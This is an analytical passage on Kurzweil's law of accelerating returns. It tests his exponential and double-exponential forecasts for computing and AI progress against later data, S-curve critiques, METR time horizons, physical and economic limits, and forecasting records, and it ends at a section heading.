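Computing has improved for eighty years, but that trend could still end, so Premise 4 needs a reason to expect it to continue. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, a theory of how technology develops, gives one. Kurzweil also uses the law to argue that progress as a whole keeps speeding up.

### How one advance helps to make the next

Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, because in both, the results of one stage become the tools of the next. DNA, for example, recorded the results of earlier evolutionary experiments, so later ones could build on them. In remarks on Edge, a website about science and ideas, he gives computers as a modern example. Engineers designed the first ones with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers. Fifty years later, a designer chose a few high-level parameters and software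 worked out twelve levels of detail below them.

As computers became better value, people also spent more on improving them, and Kurzweil (2005) expects this spending to raise the rate of improvement. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he points out that the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, but its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year by 2005.

One objection to Kurzweil's law is that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food and space. Kurzweil replies that technology depends mainly on knowledge from earlier stages, which grows with use, and on human ingenuity, which keeps supplying new options. He accepts that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but thinks technology will not approach those limits before the twenty-second century.

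In 2001, Kurzweil applied the law to all of technology and to any true evolutionary process. In his 2024 book, he narrowed it to information technologies, which he says become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. This feedback certainly exists, since nobody could lay out a chip with billions of transistors by hand. Its strength is uncertain, because the problems may become harder as fast as the tools improve.

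### The five paradigms of computing

Kurzweil accepts that no single method of computing can improve forever. He calls each method a paradigm and expects it to follow an S-curve, with another taking over as it nears its limit, so that computing power as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He counts five paradigms so far: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law describes.

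In his account on Edge, Kurzweil uses vacuum tubes to explain how one paradigm replaces another. Engineers kept making the tubes smaller until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, radios and other small devices contained transistors, and computer makers switched to them. He adds that when people see a method nearing its end, they work harder on its replacement.

In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would be the sixth paradigm. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's update of Kurzweil's chart, instead describes how the best value moved from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and then to chips specialised for neural networks. He was right that engineers would find other ways to make computing cheaper. But the new chips are still silicon integrated circuits,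 so by his classification the fifth paradigm has not ended, and it is not yet known whether a sixth will replace it in time.

The historical evidence for the pattern consists of four shifts from one computing technology to the next. Nordhaus found hardly any growth in calculations per dollar before 1945, so only two of these shifts, from tubes to transistors and from transistors to integrated circuits, fall within the period of rapid growth. Kurzweil writes that each new paradigm "picks up the pace", but in Nordhaus's data the doubling time lengthened during both.

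Other technologies have stopped improving without a successor. A reader's comment on *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that the speed record for a crewed aircraft dates from 1976, and that the Blackbird spy plane and the Concorde airliner, the fastest of their kinds, are both out of service. Another reader answered that satellites took over the Blackbird's work and that Concorde lost money. This explains why aircraft stopped getting faster, but it also means that a new paradigm arrives only if someone will pay for it, and demand for computing has been strong enough so far.

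### The mathematical model

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, turns the feedback into equations. V is the computing power that a given sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

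dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is the definition of exponential growth:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Kurzweil considers the first assumption conservative, because separate innovations often multiply each other's effects. If one doubles a computer's speed and another triples it, together they make it six times as fast.

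He then adds spending, N, which itself grows exponentially. If new knowledge depends on the total amount of computing, NV, then:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂NW

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, which rises exponentially along with spending. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The 2001 essay contains a mistake at this point. Its final formula has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which Kurzweil calls a double exponential. Multiplying the exponents gives b^(cdt²), whose growth rate rises only linearly. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution.

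The corrected model still fits Kurzweil's figures badly. It implies that tripling the growth rate takes three times the spending. By his count, the doubling time of computing power fell from three years to one during the twentieth century, so the growth rate tripled. But spending grew from the budgets of a handful of projects to a trillion dollars a year. Either most of that money did nothing to speed up progress, or each further increase in speed took far more money than the last.

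In the appendix, Kurzweil also considers stronger feedback, in which knowledge grows in proportion to W^a, where a > 1. Knowledge would then become infinite at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth. He rejects this because matter and energy are apparently finite. He prefers a version based on networks, where the value to each user grows with the logarithm of the network's size, which again produces a double exponential.

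Kurzweil doesn't consider values of a below 1. If a is one half, knowledge grows roughly with the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. The equations therefore cannot prove that progress accelerates, because the result depends on the strength of feedback he assumes.

### What happened to the double exponential

Kurzweil also fitted a curve to data on twentieth-century computers:

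calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table gives the amount of computing and the doubling time that this formula implies.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | 0.7 years |

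The doubling time did not keep shrinking. Epoch AI's recent figure is 1.7 years, about twice what the formula gives for 2025. By the end of 2025, $1,000 bought roughly a thousandth of the computing that the formula predicts. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings between the Second World War and 2001, or one about every 1.8 years, so the current pace is close to the average for that period.

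The formula also implies that a dollar would buy about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, far more than the 11,200-fold gain that Kurzweil reported in his 2024 book. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that Kurzweil's own data for 2023 fall two orders of magnitude below his forecast. He now describes the trend since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth.

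Some writers still defend the original curve. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends it to 2023 and finds that the trend has continued essentially unabated since 1900. A chart this long can easily give that impression even if growth has fallen short, because its vertical axis covers about twenty powers of ten and a hundredfold shortfall takes up only a tenth of the height. Making up that shortfall would take more than six doublings, or about eleven years at the current pace.

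Kurzweil's later dates depend on the double exponential. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of all human brains together around 2049. That takes 40 doublings from the level at the end of 2025, so at 1.7 years per doubling, $1,000 would buy that much around 2094.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known claim about the pace of change is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate in 2000. He starts from the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. It would then be twice the 2000 rate by 2010, four times by 2020 and 1,024 times by 2100. If each decade counts in full at the rate it reaches at its end, the total is:

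10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in a century is too high because it applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Smooth doubling gives (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years. He seems to take the same shortcut when he says that a century of progress will take 25 years, since smooth doubling gives about 30. These errors hardly matter to his argument, because 14,800 years of progress in a century would be almost as astonishing as 20,000.

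In Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, Felten points out that doubling every decade amounts to growth of about 7% a year. With any constant doubling time, the latest doubling period contains as much progress as all earlier history. The decade from 1992 to 2002 would then have produced as much progress as the whole period from 1,000,000 BC to 1992. Felten considers this wrong by any reasonable definition of progress.

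Kurzweil could answer that the doubling time used to be longer, since he believes that the acceleration itself has increased. That would give earlier ages more weight, but the difficulty remains within the twentieth century, which he equates with about twenty years of progress at the 2000 rate. If progress doubled every decade, the 1990s account for half of the century's progress, and the other half would have to include aeroplanes, antibiotics, television, nuclear power and the computer.

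The claim is hard to test because "progress" has no agreed unit. Saying that its rate has doubled requires a ratio scale, as does saying that intelligence has doubled. Kurzweil usually counts paradigm shifts, or fundamental changes of method, but the count depends on which changes someone judges to be fundamental.

Kurzweil applies his law to economic output, which can be measured in a defined unit. TCS Daily (2005) calculated what would happen if the rate of productivity growth doubled every decade. If productivity had grown 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, it would grow 7% a year in the next decade and 14% in the one after, raising average income from $35,000 to over $250,000 in constant dollars by 2025. American output per person actually rose by less than 50% over those twenty years. Official statistics may miss some of the value of free or greatly improved products, but they would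 have to miss a great deal for the true rise to have been sevenfold.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's other evidence for general acceleration is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Its horizontal axis shows the number of years since an event in biological evolution or technology, and its vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the next milestone, complex cells, while fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web.

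The line means that the wait from one event to the next is a roughly constant fraction of the time from the first event to the present. If that fraction is one half, an event 8,000 years ago is followed by others 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. The gaps shrink to zero on the date the chart is drawn, so milestones counted this way follow hyperbolic growth, and their rate becomes infinite on that date.

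The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should already be arriving about a week apart. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have placed the singularity in 1800.

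Kurzweil replies that the chart shows only past acceleration. This answers Drum but leaves Kelly's objection largely intact, because the chart does not determine when the acceleration should peak. If we measured time back from 2045 instead of 2005, agriculture, roughly 10,000 years ago, would move by less than half of one per cent, and earlier events by even less. Only the last few points, such as the telephone and the computer, would move noticeably, so any evidence about the date of the peak has to come from them.

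Kurzweil's own descriptions of the present illustrate Kelly's point. He had placed the bend close to 2005, but in his 2024 book he placed it in the early 2020s.

The choice of milestones also matters most for recent events, because people remember the last century in detail and tend to group remote events together. Kurzweil's chart counts the computer and the personal computer as two events, but counts the Cambrian explosion, in which the main animal body plans appeared over tens of millions of years, as one. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) doubts that such trends can predict anything and asks whether they merely connect an arbitrary selection of dots.

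In reply to this kind of criticism, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of key events, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined lists produced a thicker line with the same slope. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events into 28 milestones and found the same progression. This makes it unlikely that Kurzweil chose his events to fit the trend. But modern people compiled all the lists, so averaging them cannot remove a shared preference for recent events.

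Part of the biological acceleration also comes from following a single line of descent. The chart passes from mammals to primates, then to the human superfamily, family, genus and species. Each group lies inside the previous one, so it has to be more recent. A chart of a living bird's ancestors could show a similar narrowing. *Appendix L*, a critique of Kurzweil, compares his view of history to an acorn growing into an oak, but argues that history probably has no predetermined end.

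Technology changes much faster now than it did 50,000 years ago, when a thousand years might pass with little visible change. Any plausible list of milestones would show this. But Kurzweil's forecast also requires that the pace has kept doubling every decade in recent times. Modis calculated that continuing the exponential pattern would require more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century.

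### Whether people think linearly

Kurzweil traces the "intuitive linear view" to evolution. In his oral history for the Computer History Museum, he says linear prediction is "hard-wired in our brains", because our ancestors had to judge where a moving animal would be a moment later. Psychologists have studied a related error, exponential growth bias, since the 1970s.

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabino Sagaria showed people several years of an exponentially growing series and asked them to predict its value in 1979. Ninety per cent gave an answer less than half the correct value. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes the model that fitted their responses. If the true series is e^(bx), people answer as if it were roughly e^(βbx), where β is typically below 0.2. Someone with a β of 0.2 would expect ten doublings to multiply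 a quantity by 4 instead of 1,024. As the paper's title indicates, showing people more of the series did not help.

Later experiments confirm the error and show how much it depends on presentation. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how many people would have a disease after 30 days, starting from 974 cases. Some received the daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time. Between 111 and 116 people answered each version.

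| Information given | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who showed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% growth a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% growth a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

The typical person in this experiment vastly underestimated fast growth but did not treat it as linear. Linear growth, adding 26% of the original cases every day, would give about 8,600 cases after 30 days, and the median answer was almost twice that. The model of the 1975 results also describes exponential growth, but at much too low a rate. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) defines the bias as a tendency to turn exponential growth into linear growth. That definition is closer to Kurzweil's account, but a less extreme error fits these two sets of answers better.

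The bias also shrinks under conditions a forecaster can easily arrange. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each extrapolated 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated badly when the vertical axis was linear, especially late in the epidemic, but came close to the right values when it was logarithmic. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found much smaller errors when the numbers fell instead of rising, and about a quarter of the people shown falling numbers answered correctly. This suggests that people would find it easier to extrapolate the falling cost of a calculation than the rising number of calculations per dollar.

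Even if the tendency to imagine exponential growth as linear is hard-wired, a few sentences of instruction can also partly correct it. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes an experiment from March 2020 in which people estimated how coronavirus cases had grown over the past week. Half of them first read a short reminder that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine a constant increase. Their estimates curved upwards more strongly than those of the other half.

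These experiments support Kurzweil's claim that people intuitively underestimate exponential trends. They do not show that experts make the same mistake about technology, because most participants extrapolated from a few numbers or a graph without the tools that professional forecasters use. Participants were also given the trend in every experiment. Forecasters have to judge whether a trend will continue and at what rate, and Kurzweil got the rate wrong even though he understood exponential growth better than almost anyone.

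## Whether an exponential trend can be told from an S-curve

A forecaster who extrapolates an exponential correctly will still be wrong if the trend is the early part of an S-curve. Modis (2006) argues in *The Singularity Myth* that it always is, because all natural growth is logistic and slows as it nears a ceiling. Kurzweil, who used Modis's lists of milestones in his chart, agrees that every exponential ends eventually, so their disagreement is about timing.

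### Modis's estimate of the ceiling

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated when an S-curve starts to look different from an exponential. When the S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the beginning is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Ceiling, as a multiple of the current level |
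|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 33% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Modis expects most readers to consider a 15% gap between an exponential and an S-curve significant. The gap reaches that size when the S-curve is at 13% of its ceiling, so a trend that still looks exponential has room to grow at least sevenfold.

This calculation gives a minimum but no maximum. To estimate the maximum, Modis argues that a process below 10% of its final size can't yet affect society seriously. In his examples, growth became important at 7 to 13% of the ceiling. Cumulative American oil production had reached about 7% in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. He concludes that if computing already matters a great deal, it has reached at least about 7% of its ceiling and can grow at most about 14-fold.

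Computers had already transformed most offices by 2000, when transistor counts were still far below their ceiling. Intel's Pentium 4, released that year, had 42 million transistors. A leading processor now has more than 200 billion, so the level in 2000 was at most 0.02% of the still unknown ceiling.

In his 2006 critique, Modis applied a more generous factor of 100 to Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers in 2045. He concluded that no computer would ever exceed 10^25 FLOP/s, while Kurzweil foresaw 10^50 and beyond. Modis's ceiling is still ten billion times Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain, so even if Modis is right, machines could overtake people long before they reached it.

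### Whether a series of S-curves has a ceiling

In a reply printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil objected that he had already made the same point about S-curves. He wrote that a new paradigm takes over when an old one levels off, so the right measure is calculations per second per dollar, rather than transistor counts, which belong to a single paradigm, or the number of internet users, which can't exceed the number of people. He put the final physical limit trillions of times above the level at the time.

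Modis had already considered a succession of S-curves, and argues that they add up to a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) adds that periods of slow growth separate one curve from the next. In his model, the component curves last longest near the middle of the large one and become shorter towards its end, so someone who sees products replaced three times as often as before can infer that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted.

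Modis applied this method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone longest without a successor. Vista lasted 57% as long, and Windows 7 would last 53% as long if Windows 8 came out in 2012, as it did. From these figures he estimated that Windows had completed 69 to 80% of its development and would reach its limit by the late 2020s. The model requires lifetimes to keep shrinking, but Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP.

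The price history of computing does not settle the argument either. Growth in calculations per dollar slowed after 1975, as Modis would expect between two S-curves, but it was still 24% a year. Kurzweil replied that the trend was speeding up, which later data contradict. A large enough S-curve would look exponential throughout this period.

### How Modis's forecasts turned out

Modis also forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would follow an S-curve, growing less than eightfold more and levelling off by the late 2020s. He based the eightfold limit on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, each with twice as many transistors as the last. Intel's largest processors had 2 to 3 billion transistors when he made the forecast, which puts his ceiling at about 25 billion.

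Apple's M3 Ultra has 184 billion transistors, according to PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025), and NVIDIA's Vera processor has 227 billion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA To Dominate The AI Markets With Its Rubin Platform*. The M3 Ultra is two chips joined together, but each half still has almost four times as many transistors as Modis thought possible.

Growth has slowed a little. Between Intel's 2-billion-transistor chip of 2010 and Vera in 2026, transistor counts doubled about every 2.3 years. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors. That is 62% more than the company's B100 had in 2024. Transistor counts could still level off before 2030, but at about nine times the number Modis predicted.

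His internet forecast failed sooner. Modis wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would stop not much above 67% in the European Union. Elsewhere, he expected it to rise from 18% to 33% within ten years and then grow slowly for about a decade, though he thought Africa, China and India would go online once they had the infrastructure.

Odendaal (2026) reports in *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* that about 6 billion people, or 74% of the world's population, used the internet in 2025. Even if every American and EU citizen is online, at least 70% of everyone else must be too. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts the share at 94% in high-income countries. Low-income countries, at 23%, are the only income group still below 33%.

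Two of Modis's other examples show that a curve that fits past data well can still forecast badly. Cumulative American oil production had closely followed a logistic curve, which implied that yearly production would keep falling. Instead, it rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024, after companies learned to extract oil from shale. For the American economy, a logistic curve fitted the data three times as well as an exponential by Modis's measure of error, and he expected growth to slow from 2013. Past the midpoint of a logistic curve, each year's gain is smaller than the last, but real output rose by roughly $6 trillion in the twelve years after 2013, compared with less than $4 trillion in the twelve years before.

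### The S-curve fitted to AI time horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons, which measure AI by how long people need for the tasks it can do. The paper uses the horizons and release dates of the 15 leading systems from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The midpoint of the best-fitting curve is 6 June 2025, so by this account growth had already begun to slow when the paper appeared.

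The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, a typical error of about 5 minutes, while METR's exponential had 340, or about 18 minutes. The comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, so a curve that put it at one minute would be wrong by a factor of 30 but add less than one to the total squared error. A curve that missed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 20 would add 400. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every system.

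The S-curve has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues tested neither curve on data left out of the fit, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They consider both the S-curve and continued exponential growth plausible, and present the S-curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. The fitted curve has its midpoint in June 2025, and systems released shortly before and after that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The curve therefore levels off at roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level when the paper that fitted the curve appeared. METR had estimated its horizon at 289 minutes two months earlier, in December 2025 (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*).

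That estimate alone could not rule out the S-curve, because its 95% interval started at 109 minutes. Results from the next systems removed most of the doubt. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with an interval that started at 8.5 hours. METR's larger task suite raises some scores, but the 55% rise for GPT-5 is far too small to explain a horizon almost five times the S-curve's ceiling.

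### Several S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which the new results test less directly. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training systems to do in 2024. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for the language model and June 2026 for reasoning.

A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. On a logarithmic axis, each S-curve adds a fixed slope until its midpoint and almost nothing afterwards. With five equal curves, growth starts at five times the rate of a single curve, falls to four times when the first one levels off, and stops after the fifth. Only new breakthroughs can maintain the original rate. Kurzweil counts on new paradigms to do this, while Ge and colleagues say the data can't show whether new paradigms will come.

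The second model and METR's exponential predict similar horizons until July 2026, after which the model levels off. METR's chart ends in May, too early to show whether this happens, but both curves were already too low by then. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025 would have grown to about five hours by May 2026, less than a third of the estimate for Mythos Preview.

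Another forecast of slower growth is based on how developers train AI. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the speed of recent progress to reinforcement learning, which used to take up so little of the computing budget that developers could increase it many times over. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so the forecast was for progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

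### Why the data cannot locate a ceiling

METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no slowdown in the growth of time horizons, and because small differences in data that cover only the left side of an S-curve lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

By Modis's formula, if an exponential is 10% above the data, the ceiling is 11 times the current level. If it is 1% above, the ceiling is 101 times that level, and if there is no gap, there may be no ceiling. Telling these cases apart would require measuring time horizons to within a few per cent, but METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new suite runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

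A statistical reanalysis from early 2026, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compared four possible shapes for the growth of AI ability. It estimated the difficulty of every task along with the ability of every system, then scored each shape by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. All four did about equally well, including one with a ceiling. Their forecasts of when AI would complete much longer tasks half the time were very different:

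| Growth of the time horizon | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve in ability | almost never | almost never |

The 95% interval for the exponential's 125-year date runs from June 2031 to October 2033, which excludes the central dates of the two faster curves. An interval calculated for one curve doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. The analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from where the initial assumptions had put it.

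### Physical limits on computing

The curve cannot show where growth will stop, so the evidence has to come from the causes of the growth. The most basic limit is Landauer's, a minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 joules to erase one bit, which Carlsmith also used in his upper estimate for the brain. NVIDIA's H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for a 16-bit operation. A chip that erased only 16 bits per operation, at Landauer's limit, would use about 15 million times less energy. That leaves room for about 24 doublings in energy efficiency, which would take almost fifty years at one doubling every two years.

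Ordinary chips will stop improving much sooner, because they erase many more bits per operation and also lose energy in their wires and through leakage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up these losses in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) and estimated that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023, which is fewer than eight doublings. At the same pace, chips would reach that limit in the late 2030s.

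Even within this limit, chips could match a brain. An H100 made 200 times as efficient would perform 10^15 operations per second on 3.5 watts, less than a fifth of what a brain uses. Reaching Carlsmith's high estimate for a brain, 10^17, would take 350 watts. Matching all human brains, at Kurzweil's figure of 10^26, would take about 350 billion watts, or a tenth of the world's electricity. Emulating the electrical detail of one person's neurons, at 10^22, would take 35 million watts. Chips that avoid erasing information could in principle go below Landauer's limit, but none competes with ordinary chips yet.

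### Limits on chips, power and money

The amount of computing used to train the largest AI systems will run into economic limits earlier. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 electricity supply would allow a training run of up to about 2 × 10^29 operations, and chip production up to about 9 × 10^29. The electricity limit is about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4 in 2023. At fivefold growth a year, developers would reach it around the end of 2028. These estimates are two years old, and the memory shortage has since made chips more expensive.

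Money is at least as tight a constraint. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, and the world economy produces roughly $120 trillion. If investment grew 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have, it would pass 5% of world output in about a year and a half and exceed all of it in less than four years.

A limit on spending would slow the growth of computing without stopping it. If budgets stayed constant, computing per dollar could still rise 49% a year, so the computing available for training would double every 21 months instead of every five months. On a logarithmic axis, the line would bend but keep rising at a lower slope. A forecaster who expected an S-curve might mistake the bend for the start of a plateau. One who extended the old line would overestimate the computing available after two years by a factor of more than ten.

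Modis suggests that demand will also limit growth, because people will stop wanting more computing, just as they no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. Current AI spending shows no sign that this point is near.

### How well extrapolation works across technologies

One way to test extrapolation is to forecast from the data available in an earlier year and compare the result with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules this way on the costs of 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, by which each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by a constant percentage. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially over time, did almost as well. The two rules give nearly the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as it usually had.

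Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be, using data on 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of the cost falls by an average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock of typical size K. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead that is based on m years of data has an expected squared error of about:

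K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, which adds to the error every year. With m = 10 and shocks of about 20% a year, a forecast is typically off by a factor of 2.4 at ten years and almost 9 at thirty. The actual errors matched the derived pattern.

This supports extrapolating computing costs for a decade or two, with wide margins of error. It is weaker evidence that trends last, because Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that had not clearly improved. Their model also includes no limit on improvement, so it can't predict when a trend will level off.

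### The record of Kurzweil and other forecasters

Forecasts of what people will do with a technology are harder to make and to score. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct. Independent reviewers gave him lower scores. For *Assessing Kurzweil Predictions About 2019* (2020), Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge the predictions for 2019 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They rated more than half as clearly false, a considerably worse result than for 2009.

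One of Kurzweil's open predictions is that AI will pass as human by 2029, and he has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered his timeline highly unrealistic. AI has since come much closer to passing as human than those critics expected, even though Kurzweil's hardware forecasts were too optimistic.

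Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts covering 18 months. The largest errors came from the public and from superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. AI experts came closer but were also too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd found that they had passed $100 billion by July.

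Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but he had expected AI to solve only 32% of the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and it solved 94% by September. A researcher at METR published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and within about a month considered those for software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026). Eighteen months is a short test, and AI was improving unusually fast during that time. A method that assumed even faster growth would have scored well in this period but might fail badly in the next.

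### Estimating how long a trend will last

The writer Scott Alexander collects cases of the opposite mistake in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters predicted the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued. His leading example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. He agrees that all exponential trends end, and cites the speed record for aircraft as an example, but objects to assuming that they are ending now.

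When the causes of a trend are unknown, Alexander recommends using Lindy's law and expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has, because we are unlikely to be looking at it in its last moments. If a trend is t years old, the chance that it ends within the next s years is s/(t + s). He dates the current AI trend from 2019, so it is seven years old and the formula gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

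Under Lindy's law, the chance that a trend will end within a given period depends on how long it has already lasted. The faster growth in time horizons started in early 2024, so it has about a 40% chance of ending within two years. Rapid growth in computing per dollar began around 1945, so it has only a 6% chance of ending before 2032, when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. It has a 45% chance of ending before 2094, when $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains. Lindy's law ignores what engineers know about chips. The energy limit expected in the late 2030s makes the trend less likely to last until 2094 than the law suggests, but hardly affects its chance of lasting until 2032.

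## Whether progress speeds itself up or grows harder

Lindy's law predicts how long a trend will last from its age alone. Knowing what drives the trend should allow a better forecast, but in technology two factors have opposing effects. Better tools speed up work on the next advance, as Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds, but the remaining improvements tend to be harder because researchers usually find the easy ones first.

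### One equation for both forces

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones combined the two forces in one equation:

dA/dt = c × S^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, for example the number of calculations a dollar buys. S is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ determines how past advances affect the next one. It is above zero if better tools speed up research more than having already found the easy ideas slows it down, and below zero if the reverse is true.

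Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(φ − 1)

If φ is exactly 1, A drops out of the right-hand side, so a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth.

If φ is below 1 and research effort stays constant, the growth rate falls as technology advances. Technology keeps growing exponentially only if effort does too. When effort grows at rate n, technology grows at rate λn/(1 − φ). For example, if λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, effort that grows 5% a year sustains 10% annual growth in technology.

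If machines could do research, better technology would mean more research effort. If S is proportional to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = k × A^(λ + φ), where k is a constant. Growth is exponential if λ + φ equals 1, as in Kurzweil's basic model, and slower than exponential if the sum is lower. If the sum exceeds 1, growth is hyperbolic. Starting from a growth rate g, technology becomes infinite after 1/(g × (λ + φ − 1)) years.

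### The research behind Moore's law

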